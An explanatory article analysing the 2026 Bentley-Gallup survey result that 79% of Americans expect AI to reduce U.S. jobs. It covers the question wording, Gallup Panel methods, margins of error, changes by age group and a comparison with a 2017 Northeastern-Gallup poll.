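# Americans' expectation of AI job losses in the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey

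## What the survey asked and what it found in 2026

The Bentley-Gallup Business in Society survey is a yearly poll of U.S. adults conducted by the polling company Gallup. Most of its questions concern business, such as whether companies make people's lives better, how well they treat their workers, and whether they should take public positions on current events. Since 2023 the survey has also covered artificial intelligence (AI). It asks whether AI will increase the total number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, decrease it or have no effect on it. In May 2026, 79% of respondents expected a decrease, the highest share in the four years Gallup has asked the question. In addition, 39% said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Gallup's article *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports both results.

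### Sponsors and history

Gallup's partner in the survey is Bentley University, a business school in Waltham, Massachusetts. The first survey ran from June 8 to 19, 2022, and 5,757 adults responded. Bentley called it the Force for Good survey at the time. In *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Initiative*, a description on the website of AACSB, which accredits business schools, Bentley says it has long believed that companies can and should do good for society. It wants the survey to inform public discussion of what people expect of business.

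The published reports describe a partnership but contain no information about who pays for it. Gallup selects the respondents, gathers and weights their answers, and holds the copyright in the reports. Bentley's president writes the forewords, and its professors comment on the findings on the university's website. Bentley promotes business as a force for good, so it has some interest in how business fares in the poll, but that interest is hard to see in the AI questions. Both questions offer a favorable, an unfavorable and a middle answer, and the results have not been flattering to AI or the companies that use it.

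The Business in Society survey has had five annual waves, or rounds, from 2022 to 2026. Gallup (2023) added the AI questions in the second wave, when the survey took up several new issues facing companies. Four waves have included AI, so a "record" in this series means the highest of four numbers. Those four waves took place about a year apart, each between late April and mid-May.

For the 2026 wave, Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults from May 4 to 11. They were members of the Gallup Panel, a standing group recruited by random selection. The AI article came out in late July, and Price (2026) posted its opening paragraphs on the library-news site infoDOCKET on July 29. The full report, released later in the year, covers much more than AI. Opinion of business also fell, with 61% of adults saying businesses have a positive impact on people's lives, down from 65% in 2025 and the first drop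 since the survey began.

### The wording of the two questions

In the jobs question, Gallup asks people how they think AI will affect "the total number of jobs in the United States" during the coming decade. The wording in Gallup (2025) is the same as in 2023, and the 2026 article treats the newest answers as part of the same series.

Respondents choose among three answers, which Gallup's 2023 chart labeled as an increase in the number of jobs, no effect, and a decrease. Chart labels are sometimes shorter than the text respondents see on screen, and Fox Business' *Study finds 75% of U.S. adults expect job pool to shrink* quoted the middle answer that year with "no impact" in place of "no effect". Gallup's writers use "decrease" and "reduce" interchangeably. Marken and Nicola's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* has "reduce" in its title and "decrease" in its first sentence.

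The harm question begins "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence" (Gallup, 2024), and respondents complete it with more harm than good, equal amounts of harm and good, or more good than harm. Gallup has described the middle answer as a view that AI is neutral on balance. A person who thinks AI does enormous good and enormous harm would choose that answer, and so would a person who thinks it does little of either. People with no firm opinion may also choose it.

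The harm question is about the present and covers everything AI does, from homework help to medical advice, while the jobs question calls for a forecast of a single quantity. Neither question, as Gallup prints it, includes a definition of artificial intelligence, so one respondent may have had a chatbot in mind and another a driverless truck.

### The 2026 answers

In the 2026 survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to decrease the number of jobs, according to Gallup's article, and 6% expected an increase, according to the news site Semafor. That leaves about 15% who expected no effect, though rounding could move that figure by a point.

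| Question | Answer | Share of US adults, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on the total number of US jobs over ten years | Decrease | 79% |
| | No effect | about 15% |
| | Increase | 6% |
| Harm and good done by AI | More harm than good | 39% |
| | Equal amounts of both | 52% |
| | More good than harm | 9% |

Here, the job-loss expectation means the first answer in the table, that AI will lead to fewer jobs, and the harm-over-good view means the answer that AI does more harm than good. About four in five adults hold the job-loss expectation, and they outnumber those who expect more jobs by about thirteen to one. Only a minority of adults hold the harm-over-good view, since just over half do not take a side on whether AI does more harm or more good. Among those who do take a side, people who see more harm outnumber those who see more good by more than four to one.

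Pollsters report changes between waves in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. The share of Americans who expect AI to cause job losses rose six points, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, which is about 8% of the earlier figure. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose eight points, from 31% to 39%. Because that share started lower, its proportional rise was much larger, about a quarter.

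The 79% figure is easy to confuse with others, because the same number appears elsewhere in the Bentley-Gallup survey for questions unrelated to the number of jobs. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives 79% as its headline figure for the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who do not trust businesses to use AI. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 79% of adults had seen advertisements in the past 30 days that looked AI-made. In the 2023 wave, 79% of all adults said they had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly.

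### What an answer of "fewer jobs" leaves open

The 79% is the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs by any amount. Gallup does not ask how many jobs they expect to be lost, so someone who expects the country to have half a percent fewer jobs in 2036 gives the same answer as someone who expects most paid work to have disappeared. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many Americans foresee mass unemployment. More people expect a reduction than in 2025, but the survey doesn't show whether the typical person expects a bigger one.

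The answer also doesn't specify when in the decade jobs would be lost. It would fit a slump in 2028 followed by a partial recovery, or a decline that starts in 2035. The decade ended in 2033 for people surveyed in 2023 and ends in 2036 for those surveyed in 2026. Someone who has always expected AI to start cutting employment around 2035 would correctly answer "no effect" in 2023 and "decrease" in 2026 without changing their mind. Probably few people have so exact a forecast, but the shifting period will affect some answers.

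Far fewer people report a personal job fear when Gallup asks workers about their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. This question measures workers' worry about their own jobs and covers technology in general, while the job-loss expectation is a prediction about AI's effect on the national number of jobs, which retired people can make as well as workers. A worker can therefore hold the job-loss expectation without having a personal job fear.

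The jobs question measures what people expect and has no scale for concern. Gallup's article nevertheless presents the result under a heading about rising "concern" and describes which age groups' worry has grown most. Most of those who expect fewer jobs presumably dislike the prospect, but a person could welcome it, perhaps as a release from dull work, or accept it in exchange for cheaper goods. Gallup does measure concern directly elsewhere in the survey. In 2025 it asked how concerned people were about six uses of AI, and 83% were at least somewhat concerned about its use in hiring decisions.

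### Fewer jobs than when?

"Reduce" in the question could mean that there will be fewer jobs in 2036 than there are today, or fewer than there would have been without AI.

AI can leave a country with fewer jobs than it would otherwise have, even while the total grows. For example, population growth alone might take a country from 100 jobs today to 106 in ten years. If AI holds the number to 103, it has reduced the total by three, although the country has three more jobs than it started with. AI can also increase the number of jobs while the total falls. In a country with an aging workforce, the number might fall from 100 to 96 without AI but only to 98 with it.

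Read strictly, Gallup's wording favors a comparison with a future without AI, because it is about the effect AI will have. Few respondents are likely to work through that, and many probably picture a country with fewer jobs than now. The three answers do not distinguish between these readings, which matters for checking the public's forecast against events. Growth in total employment over the coming years would count against the simpler forecast but not against the stricter one, because nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without AI.

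A fall in the total number of jobs is also different from the loss of particular jobs. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* projected that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and code) would reduce employment in several business and office occupations and have a mixed effect on computer occupations. Whether the national total falls depends on how such losses compare with gains elsewhere. If some employers cut two million clerical jobs and others create two million jobs of other kinds, the correct answer to Gallup's question is "no effect", even if the change is hard on the clerks. The total can also shrink without layoffs if firms stop replacing people who retire.

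Gallup's summaries tend to blur the difference between some people losing their jobs and the country having fewer jobs overall. In its 2025 report, Gallup wrote that Americans expect people to lose their jobs because of AI, but almost any new technology puts some people out of work. Taken literally, the answer that 79% of adults chose is a stronger prediction that AI will reduce the total number of jobs in the country because new work will not make up for the losses. Some of them may only have meant that AI will put people out of work.

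### The two answers compared with 2023

Gallup wrote at the start of its 2026 article that more Americans than in past years think AI does more harm than good and expect it to reduce jobs. The share expecting job losses was 79%, the highest in the series, compared with 75% in 2023 and 2024 and 73% in 2025. The claim about harm is true only in comparison with 2024 and 2025, when the share was 31%. The 2026 share was 39%, just below the 40% recorded in 2023, and Gallup describes it later in the article as nearly matching the 2023 figure.

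In 2026, 27% of adults said they trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the 21% of 2023. Gallup sums up the survey's results as two years of improving attitudes followed by a cooling. That describes the answers on harm and trust well enough, but it fits the answers on jobs less well, because the only improvement there was a two-point dip in 2025. Compared with 2023, Americans are more likely to expect job losses, about as likely to call AI mostly harmful, and somewhat more likely to trust the businesses that use it. If Americans had generally soured on AI since 2023, all three measures should have worsened.

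## How the survey is made and how far its changes can be trusted

Gallup draws respondents for the Bentley-Gallup survey from the Gallup Panel, which it started in 2004 and which has about 100,000 members. Whether a rise from 73% to 79% reflects a change in public opinion depends on how those members joined, how many answer, and how Gallup adjusts their answers.

### From recruitment to a published percentage

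Gallup recruits panel members by dialing random landline and cellphone numbers or by contacting randomly selected home addresses, and it does not accept volunteers. People who join by mail must register with a single-use code, which keeps out bots and people who take surveys for a living. About one in ten of those approached agree to join, according to the panel's FAQ (Gallup, 2022).

Members leave the panel continually, so Gallup recruits new ones by telephone every month. Three or four times a year, it also mails invitations to particular kinds of household, such as those likely to include an adult under 30. Members under 30 leave at a higher rate than average, as do Black and Hispanic members and people with no education beyond high school. The targeted mailings make some households more likely than others to be invited, although Gallup describes the chances as equal in its general description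 of the panel. Gallup records these probabilities and corrects for them later.

For each survey, Gallup usually draws a stratified sample from the panel, dividing the members into demographic groups and inviting more people from the groups that tend not to reply. The Bentley-Gallup survey is a web survey, and members typically receive about $5 for completing one. Around 40% of those invited to a 15-minute survey finish it within a week. At that rate, Gallup would have needed about 8,200 invitations to get the 3,270 responses of 2026.

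Gallup then weights the responses, so some people's answers count for more than others'. Each person starts with a base weight that offsets their chance of selection, so someone half as likely as average to receive an invitation counts twice as much. Gallup then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the adult population in age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, and region. The population figures come from the Current Population Survey, a large monthly household survey by the U.S. Census Bureau.

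Suppose adults under 30 are 20% of the population but only 10% of respondents. Gallup would count each of them as two people and everyone else as about 0.89 of a person. That correction may make the sample less representative by education, so Gallup uses raking, which adjusts for one characteristic after another and repeats the cycle until all of them match the population.

The published percentage is the total weight of the people who chose an answer, divided by the total weight of everyone who answered. Gallup rounds it to a whole number, so 79% could be anything from 78.5% to just under 79.5%. Because the earlier figure is rounded too, a published rise of six points could be anything from just over five to just under seven before rounding.

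### How an opt-in panel differs

In a panel like Gallup's, the pollster picks people at random and knows how likely each was to receive an invitation. People sign themselves up for an opt-in panel, so nobody knows that probability, and the pollster has to make the sample resemble the public by other means. Opt-in panels often reward their members, and Gallup pays its members too.

YouGov, a polling company whose panel members sign themselves up, uses matching to make its samples resemble the population. For a University of Massachusetts Lowell survey, it interviewed 1,092 people and kept the 1,000 who best matched a model of the adult population by gender, age, race and education (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, 2026, *National Survey of American Adults*). YouGov then weighted them on further characteristics, including their vote in the 2024 presidential election.

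The accuracy of a YouGov survey depends on whether people who join YouGov think like others of the same age, education and voting record. Gallup relies less on that kind of assumption but still needs it, because about nine in ten people turn down its invitation to join.

### Margin of error and design effect

The margin of error is the range around a survey percentage that allows for chance in drawing the sample. Pollsters usually give it at the 95% confidence level. If Gallup drew many samples the same way and put the margin around each result, about 95% of those ranges would contain the figure it would get by surveying the whole population with the same method.

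For a share *p* (written as a decimal) and a sample of *n* people, the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*D* × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

*D* is the design effect, the factor by which weighting makes an estimate more variable than it would be in a simple random sample of the same size. Weighting adds variability because the result leans heavily on a few people with large weights. With weights *w*, a common approximation is:

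*D* ≈ *n* × (sum of *w*²) / (sum of *w*)²

*D* is 1 when everyone has the same weight. If half the sample has a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, *D* is 1.25, and 1,000 respondents are as informative as 800 with equal weights. Pollsters call the 800 the effective sample size.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania published all the numbers needed to check the first formula against its summer 2026 AI survey. With 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67, the formula gives a margin of ±3.49 points for a share of 50%, and Annenberg reported ±3.48.

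Gallup does not list the survey's design effect, but its published margins of error include it, so it can be calculated from them. A simple random sample of 3,007 people, the size of the 2025 wave, would have a margin of ±1.79 points. Gallup gives ±2.8, which is 1.57 times as large. The design effect is the square of that ratio, or about 2.5.

| Wave | Field dates | Adults | Margin near 50% | Implied design effect | Effective sample size |
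|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | May 8–15 | 5,458 | ±1.8 | 1.8 | about 3,000 |
| 2024 | April 29–May 6 | 5,835 | ±2.1 | 2.7 | about 2,200 |
| 2025 | May 5–12 | 3,007 | ±2.8 | 2.5 | about 1,200 |
| 2026 | May 4–11 | 3,270 | about ±2.7 (estimate) | 2.5 (assumed) | about 1,300 |

Gallup's article on the 2026 results and its web page for the survey don't give the margin of error. The estimate in the last row assumes that the 2026 wave had the same design effect as the 2025 wave, which had a similar sample size.

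These design effects are rather high. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 members of its own randomly recruited panel in February 2026 and reported a margin of error of ±1.6 percentage points, which implies a design effect of about 1.4. The 2024 Bentley-Gallup wave had a wider margin even though it had more respondents.

The margin of error is widest at 50% and narrows toward 0% and 100%. For the 2024 wave, Bentley-Gallup (2024) gives ±2.1 points for shares around 50% and ±1.3 points for shares around 10% or 90%. At 79%, the estimated margin for 2026 is about ±2.2 points.

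### Testing the rise from 73% to 79%

Both waves contain sampling error, so the margin on a change is wider than the margin on either figure alone. It is narrower than the two margins added together, because the errors will sometimes partly cancel. For independent samples, the rule is:

margin on the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

The margin of error is ±2.5 points for the 73% from 2025 and about ±2.2 for the 79% from 2026. The margin on the change between them is the square root of 2.5² + 2.2², or about 3.3 points. The measured rise is six points, so the 95% interval for the true rise runs from about three points to about nine. If opinion had stayed the same, sampling error alone would produce a gap this large about once in 2,500 tries.

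The result holds despite rounding, because even a five-point rise would exceed the margin of error. The borrowed design effect also makes little difference. The 2026 design effect would have to be above 15 for sampling error to account for a six-point rise, and the highest in the series so far is 2.7.

The same calculation for other changes in the survey gives mixed results:

| Answer | Waves | Shares | Change in points | Margin on the change |
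|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce jobs | 2025 to 2026 | 73% to 79% | +6 | ±3.3 |
| AI will reduce jobs | 2024 to 2025 | 75% to 73% | −2 | ±3.1 |
| AI will reduce jobs | 2024 to 2026 | 75% to 79% | +4 | ±2.8 |
| AI will reduce jobs | 2023 to 2026 | 75% to 79% | +4 | ±2.7 |
| AI does more harm than good | 2025 to 2026 | 31% to 39% | +8 | ±3.7 |
| AI does more harm than good | 2023 to 2026 | 40% to 39% | −1 | ±3.2 |
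| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 2025 to 2026 | 31% to 27% | −4 | ±3.5 |

The dip in the share expecting job losses, from 75% in 2024 to 73% in 2025, is within the margin of error and may not have happened. The interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about one. If the 2025 sample happened to come out low, it would exaggerate the rise in 2026. The four-point rise from 2024 to 2026 doesn't depend on the 2025 sample and is slightly larger than its margin, so the 2026 figure is a record by more than sampling error. The rise since 2025 in the view that AI does more harm than good is even clearer.

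The fall in trust is less certain, because the drop before rounding could have been as small as three points, which would be within the margin of error.

### Changes within age groups

Some of the largest changes in Gallup's 2026 article are in subgroups, but Gallup doesn't publish sample sizes or margins of error for them. Smaller groups have wider margins. For example, a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC, 2026) had a margin of ±2.9 points for all 2,140 adults but ±6.6 for the 405 who did not side with either main party.

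Without the sample sizes, the test can be turned around to find how many people a group would need in each wave for its change to exceed the margin. Using a design effect of 2.5:

| Group and answer | Shares, 2025 to 2026 | People needed in each wave |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29, AI will reduce jobs | 62% to 75% | about 240 |
| Ages 45–59, AI will reduce jobs | 75% to 84% | about 380 |
| Ages 18–29, AI will increase jobs | 14% to 5% | about 200 |
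| Ages 18–29, AI does more harm than good | 36% to 47% | about 380 |
| Republicans, trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 41% to 35% | about 1,250 |

The 13-point rise among adults under 30 is probably larger than its margin of error. Under-30s were about a fifth of adults after weighting in a CBS News/YouGov (2026) poll, and the same share of Gallup's 2025 wave would be 600 people. The real number is probably lower, since young people are harder to keep on a panel. A Fox News (2026) poll had a margin of ±6.5 points for under-30s and ±2.5 for the full sample, which implies that the young group had only about 15% of the sample's effective size. At that share, Gallup would have had about 450 under-30s in 2025, still well above the 240 needed for a 13-point change to exceed its margin. The margin on the change would be about ±9.5 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from about four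 to 22 points.

These calculations assume that each group has the same design effect as the whole sample, which is only roughly right. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures for the three party groups imply design effects between about 1.5 and 2.1, compared with 1.9 overall.

Gallup's article also highlights the groups that moved most, which makes their changes harder to trust. If four age groups are each tested separately at the 95% level, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one will appear to change through sampling alone. A stricter test that allows for four comparisons would require about 390 under-30s in each wave, which Gallup probably also had.

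The data support a rise among both adults under 30 (13 points) and those aged 45 to 59 (nine points), but do not establish which rise was larger. With groups of plausible sizes, the margin of error on the four-point difference would be more than ten points. For Republicans, even the direction of the change in trust is uncertain. They were about 30% of adults in the CBS poll, and the same share of Gallup's 2025 wave would be about 900 people, fewer than the 1,250 needed to establish the direction.

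### Errors outside the margin

A margin of error accounts only for chance in selecting people. Gallup (2026) says in its methods statement for another poll that May that question wording and practical difficulties can also add error or bias.

Most people approached do not take part, which is the most obvious practical difficulty. If 10% of those approached join the panel and 40% of those invited to a survey complete it, about 4% of the original group answers, even before allowing for members who have left. Such rates are normal for this kind of poll. AP-NORC's *May 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 6.6%, and Pew's was 3% in February 2026, even though 87% of the panel members invited to that survey responded.

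A low response rate makes a result wrong only if people who take part differ from those who don't in ways that weighting fails to correct. Suppose that, after weighting, 79% of the kind of people who answer Gallup's surveys expect job losses, compared with 75% of other adults. If the first group makes up only 4% of adults, the true national figure would be just over 75%. The survey would be almost four points too high, and interviewing more people of the same kind would not reduce the error.

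This sort of error affects comparisons between years less. If the survey were four points too high in both 2025 and 2026, the six-point rise would still be correct. Non-response could create a false rise of that size only if the gap between participants and everyone else had changed by about six points in a year, for example because people worried about AI had become more eager to answer surveys about business. Such a large change seems unlikely, because Gallup used the same panel both times and interviewed similar numbers of people.

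The comparison with 2023 is less reliable because the implied design effect rose from 1.8 that year to 2.7 in 2024. Either Gallup had to correct the 2024 sample more to match the population, or it changed how it sampled or weighted.

Gallup can reach about 80,000 of its 100,000 members by email and can mail questionnaires to the rest, but a web survey leaves out anyone without internet access. Gallup warned in 2022 that the offline population matters most when a survey's topic is related to internet use, as attitudes to AI probably are. AP-NORC included some people who are offline by conducting 53 of its 1,117 interviews in May 2026 by telephone.

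Repeated interviewing can also change people's answers. Gallup's panel members agree to take surveys regularly, and someone who often answers questions about AI may start paying more attention to news about it. Few members are likely to have answered the Bentley-Gallup jobs question two years in a row. The 3,270 respondents in 2026 were about 4% of the members reachable by email, so if Gallup had chosen them at random, only about 120 people from the 2025 wave would have appeared again. But members may well have answered questions about AI in other Gallup surveys. Gallup's descriptions of the panel don't estimate how much this affects answers. As with non-response, a constant effect would distort each year's results more than the change between years.

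The jobs question appears to have no "not sure" answer. In 2023, Marken and Nicola reported that 75% expected a decrease, 19% no effect and 6% an increase, which add up to 100%. Gallup may have excluded people who skipped the question, but it evidently did not count uncertainty as an answer. It did count it on a tariff question in 2025, when 9% were unsure whether tariffs do more harm or good. Anyone without a view on AI and jobs therefore had to pick a forecast or skip the question, so some of the 79% may be guesses.

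### Four waves are few for a trend

The test of the 2025 and 2026 figures compares only two dates, and four waves are very little evidence for a trend across the whole series. The best-fitting straight line through 75%, 75%, 73% and 79% rises by one percentage point a year, but the standard error of that slope, a measure of its uncertainty, is 1.2 points, so the figures are consistent with no trend. Nearly all of the movement came between 2025 and 2026, and the line cannot show whether the next figure will rise, fall or stay the same.

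Yearly surveys can also miss large swings. AP-NORC has asked Americans dozens of times since 2017 whether the country is heading in the right direction. In April 2022, 29% said it was. The share dropped to 14% in June, returned to 27% by September and was 25% the following April. A pollster who asked only in April would have recorded a four-point decline and missed the larger fall and recovery in between. Gallup asks about AI and jobs once each spring, so the 79% could be part of a steady rise, a new stable level, or a brief peak in May.

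## The job-loss answer from 2023 to 2026, and a forerunner from 2017

The share of adults who told Gallup they expected AI job losses hardly changed from 2023 to 2025. It was 75% in 2023 and 2024 and 73% in 2025, a dip within sampling error. In 2026 it rose to 79%, so the whole increase since 2023 came in the last year.

In 2017, before the Bentley-Gallup series began, 73% of Americans surveyed by Gallup and Northeastern University already expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created.

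### Where the extra six points came from

A rise in one answer has to come out of the other two, and the published figures are less complete for those.

| Wave | Decrease | No effect | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| 2024 | 75% | 25% for both together | |
| 2025 | 73% | about 18–19% (estimate) | about 8–9% (estimate) |
| 2026 | 79% | about 15% | 6% |

Marken and Nicola reported the shares for all three answers in 2023. For 2024, the text of Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives only the share who expected a decrease, three-quarters, which leaves a quarter for the other two answers combined. The 6% for 2026 comes from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

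The 2025 estimate is based on Gallup's figures by age for that year, when 14% of adults under 30 expected AI to increase the number of jobs, compared with 6% to 9% in the older age groups. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, the national share is 8% or 9%, which leaves 18% or 19% for "no effect".

On these figures, the share expecting job losses rose six points in 2026, while the share expecting more jobs fell two or three points and the share expecting no effect fell three or four. Gallup interviews a different sample each year, so these are net changes, and some people may have become more optimistic while a larger number became less so.

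The share of Americans who expect AI to increase the number of jobs was 6% in both 2023 and 2026, though it was slightly higher in 2025. Over the same period, the share expecting job losses rose four points, matching a four-point fall in the share who think AI will make no difference to the number of jobs.

### Which age groups changed

In 2023, older people were more likely than younger people to expect AI job losses. Marken and Nicola reported that two-thirds of adults aged 18 to 29 expected them, compared with 72% of those aged 30 to 44, 79% of those 45 to 59, and 80% of those 60 and older.

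For 2026, Gallup gives figures for the two age groups whose answers changed most, adults under 30 and those aged 45 to 59. The estimates below of the average for everyone else are based on these figures and the national totals, and assume that under-30s are a fifth of adults and people aged 45 to 59 are a quarter.

| Expecting AI to reduce jobs | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | about 67% | 62% | 75% |
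| Ages 45–59 | 79% | 75% | 84% |
| Ages 30–44 and 60 or older, combined (estimate) | about 76% | about 76% | about 78% |
| All adults | 75% | 73% | 79% |

The six-point national rise was concentrated in two separate age groups, with people in their thirties and early forties between them. A 13-point rise in a fifth of the population adds 2.6 points to the national figure, and a nine-point rise in a quarter of it adds a little over two. The two groups therefore account for nearly five of the six points, although they make up less than half of adults. The figure for other adults rose by only about two points, which rounding and sampling error could easily produce.

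Part of the rise in both groups reversed an earlier fall. The share of under-30s expecting job losses dropped about five points between 2023 and 2025, then rose 13. Among those aged 45 to 59, it dropped four points and then rose nine. Since the series began in 2023, the share has therefore risen about eight points among under-30s and five among those aged 45 to 59.

#### Young adults caught up with their elders

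Young adults had the largest rise, but they are still less likely than older adults to expect job losses. The national and under-30 figures imply that about 77% of people aged 30 and older expected a decrease in 2023, 76% in 2025 and 80% in 2026. The gap between the two groups was about ten points in 2023, 14 in 2025 and five in 2026. The under-30s remain nine points behind people aged 45 to 59, because that group also became more pessimistic that year.

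Optimism about jobs fell especially fast among the young. The share of under-30s who thought AI would increase the number of jobs fell from 14% in 2025 to 5% in 2026, about the same as the national figure. If the three answers add up to 100%, the share expecting no effect fell from 24% to 20%. The loss of optimists therefore accounts for roughly nine points of the 13-point rise in the share expecting fewer jobs. Among older adults, by contrast, few expected more jobs in 2025, and most of their smaller shift came from a decline in "no effect" answers.

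The 14% may have been unusually high. In 2023, 6% of all adults expected more jobs. If 14% of under-30s had thought so then, the average among everyone else would have been just 4%. Young people's optimism more likely grew for a year or two and then disappeared, although the national figure alone is not enough to confirm this.

About one-twelfth of the age group also changes each year, as people turning 30 leave and people turning 18 join. Even if the newcomers were 20 points more likely to expect job losses than the people they replaced, the group's figure would rise by less than two points. Most of the measured change must therefore come from young people changing their minds or from sampling error.

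### Education and political party

In 2023, opinion differed by education about as much as by age. Among adults without a bachelor's degree, 80% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 68% of those with a degree. Gallup said in its full report that year that concern about the job market was especially high among people without a degree and among those aged 45 or older.

Neither Gallup's article on the 2026 results nor Bentley University's page of highlights breaks down the jobs answer by education or party. The national 79% could reflect very different changes among adults with and without degrees. The 2023 percentages imply that about six in ten adults had no degree. If 80% of that group still expected job losses in 2026, the share of graduates who did would have had to rise from 68% to about 77% to produce the national figure, and the gap between the groups would have almost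 closed. If graduates had stayed at 68%, the share of non-graduates would have had to reach about 86%, and the gap would have grown to 18 points.

Differences by party are even harder to assess. Gallup's 2026 article compares Republicans with other groups on whether they trust businesses to use AI, but this is weak evidence of whether they expect job losses, because someone can trust companies to handle AI responsibly and still expect them to need fewer workers.

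### The 2017 Northeastern-Gallup survey

Gallup had asked about AI and jobs five and a half years before the first Bentley-Gallup jobs question. Northeastern University and Gallup surveyed 3,297 U.S. adults by mail from September 15 to October 10, 2017. The survey had 58 questions, and the margin of error for the whole sample was ±2 points.

When asked how an increase in the use of AI would affect the number of jobs in the country, 73% of respondents said it would eliminate more jobs than it created, 14% said it would create more than it eliminated, and 13% said it would have no impact.

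Opinion varied most by occupation. Among blue-collar workers, a group that included clerical and office workers, 82% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, compared with 71% of white-collar workers. The share was 90% among people who worked in installation, maintenance, repair and manufacturing, and 61% among those in education and science, the lowest for any line of work.

Education made almost no difference. Among people without a bachelor's degree, 74% expected a net loss, compared with 72% of those with one. In the 2023 survey the gap was 12 points. Young people were no more hopeful than their elders. Among adults aged 18 to 35, 78% expected a net loss, as did 75% of those aged 36 to 50. Both figures are above the national 73%, so the share among people over 50 must have been lower. This reverses the 2023 age pattern, but the margins of error for the two younger groups were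 ±6 and ±5 points, so the differences may be due to chance. Either way, the survey is no evidence that young Americans have always been more optimistic on this question.

Nevertheless, 79% of people described AI's effect on their own lives so far as very or mostly positive, and 74% expected its effect to be positive in ten years. Those aged 18 to 35 were the most favorable, with 89% reporting a positive effect. Of all adults, 76% agreed that AI would fundamentally change how people work and live over the next decade, and 77% of that group thought the change would be for the better.

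Some 63% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, and 70% wanted tighter federal regulation to keep consumers' data private when businesses use AI. Workers were much less worried about their own jobs than about jobs nationwide, a difference that also appears in later polls.

Another question in the survey is easy to confuse with the one about net job losses. It asked whether new technology (including AI) or immigration and offshoring was the greater threat to U.S. jobs over the next decade. Gallup reported that 58% chose technology and 42% chose immigration and offshoring. Democrats chose technology by 67% to 33%, while Republicans were almost evenly divided. Because the question only compared two threats, a person who thought AI would eliminate millions of jobs could still have chosen immigration and offshoring. The party difference therefore does not show that Republicans expected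 AI to eliminate fewer jobs.

### Why the 2017 figure does not belong in the series

The 2017 survey differs from the Bentley-Gallup surveys in too many ways for its 73% to be treated as part of the same trend as their four figures. Together, the five figures therefore don't establish that opinion stayed the same for eight years before rising in 2026.

Northeastern and Gallup mailed paper questionnaires, in English and Spanish, to randomly selected home addresses. They asked the adult with the next birthday in each household to respond, a simple way of choosing one person at random. Unlike the web-based Bentley-Gallup survey, a mail survey can reach people who are offline or who would answer one questionnaire but not join a panel.

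The wording of the jobs question also changed. Both versions offer three answers about the net effect on jobs, but in 2017 respondents compared the jobs AI would eliminate with those it would create, while since 2023 they have said what will happen to the total number of jobs. The 2017 wording mentioned job creation, which might have made people more hopeful, but it also mentioned job elimination, which might have had the opposite effect. The mention of job creation may explain why 14% expected a net gain in 2017 and only 6% expected an increase in 2023, but opinion may also have changed between the surveys.

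The 2017 question had no time limit either. Someone who expected AI to create jobs at first but destroy many more after 20 years could have answered that it would eliminate more jobs than it created. That person would have to answer the Bentley-Gallup question differently, because it covers only the next ten years.

Above all, people had a different technology in mind. Northeastern and Gallup defined AI broadly, as computers, robots or other technology that can do human tasks and can also learn and do things humans may not be able to do. Their examples of AI already in use included navigation programs and streaming services, and the survey included several questions about self-driving vehicles. Respondents who expected a net loss of jobs were asked which kinds of work AI would eliminate first, and their top choices were manufacturing and construction (62%), retail (55%) and transportation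 (52%). Only 15% picked the arts, entertainment and media, and 9% law or public policy.

Those answers suggest that people were thinking of robots, automated checkouts and driverless trucks. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, made AI better known as something that writes and answers questions. When Gallup first asked the Bentley-Gallup jobs question six months later, many people would have pictured something different from the same term, "artificial intelligence". That difference may also help explain why the education gap varied so much between the two surveys, although the change in method could have contributed.

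Because of these differences, the near match between 73% in 2017 and 75% in 2023 does not show that ChatGPT left opinion unchanged. If ChatGPT made people more pessimistic by eight points, and the new method and wording lowered the result by six, the published figures would still be only two points apart. Neither survey has data from between October 2017 and May 2023, so opinion could also have changed a lot and then changed back.

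### An old expectation alongside a favorable view

A rough comparison is still possible because the 2017 result was so lopsided. For the true share expecting a net loss to have been below half, the method and wording would have had to inflate the figure by more than 23 points. A difference of a few points between mail and web surveys is plausible, but one that large is not. Most Americans therefore expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country at least five years before ChatGPT existed. The rise in 2026, whatever its cause, added to a majority that was already large.

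In 2017, many adults who expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs also viewed it favorably. If 73% of adults expected a net loss and 79% described AI's effect on their own lives as positive, at least 52% must have given both answers, because the two shares add up to 152%. Among adults aged 18 to 35, the same calculation gives at least 67%.

These views were consistent, since a driver could be grateful for a navigation program and still expect automated trucks to put other drivers out of work. In 2017, more than half of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs but did not dislike its effect on their own lives. The 79% is not directly comparable to the 9% who gave the favorable answer to the Bentley-Gallup question on harm and good in 2026. The older question was about people's own lives, while the newer one is about AI in general and has a middle answer that about half of adults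 choose. The difference between the two figures therefore greatly exaggerates any loss of goodwill.

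## How far job-loss expectations go with the view that AI does more harm than good

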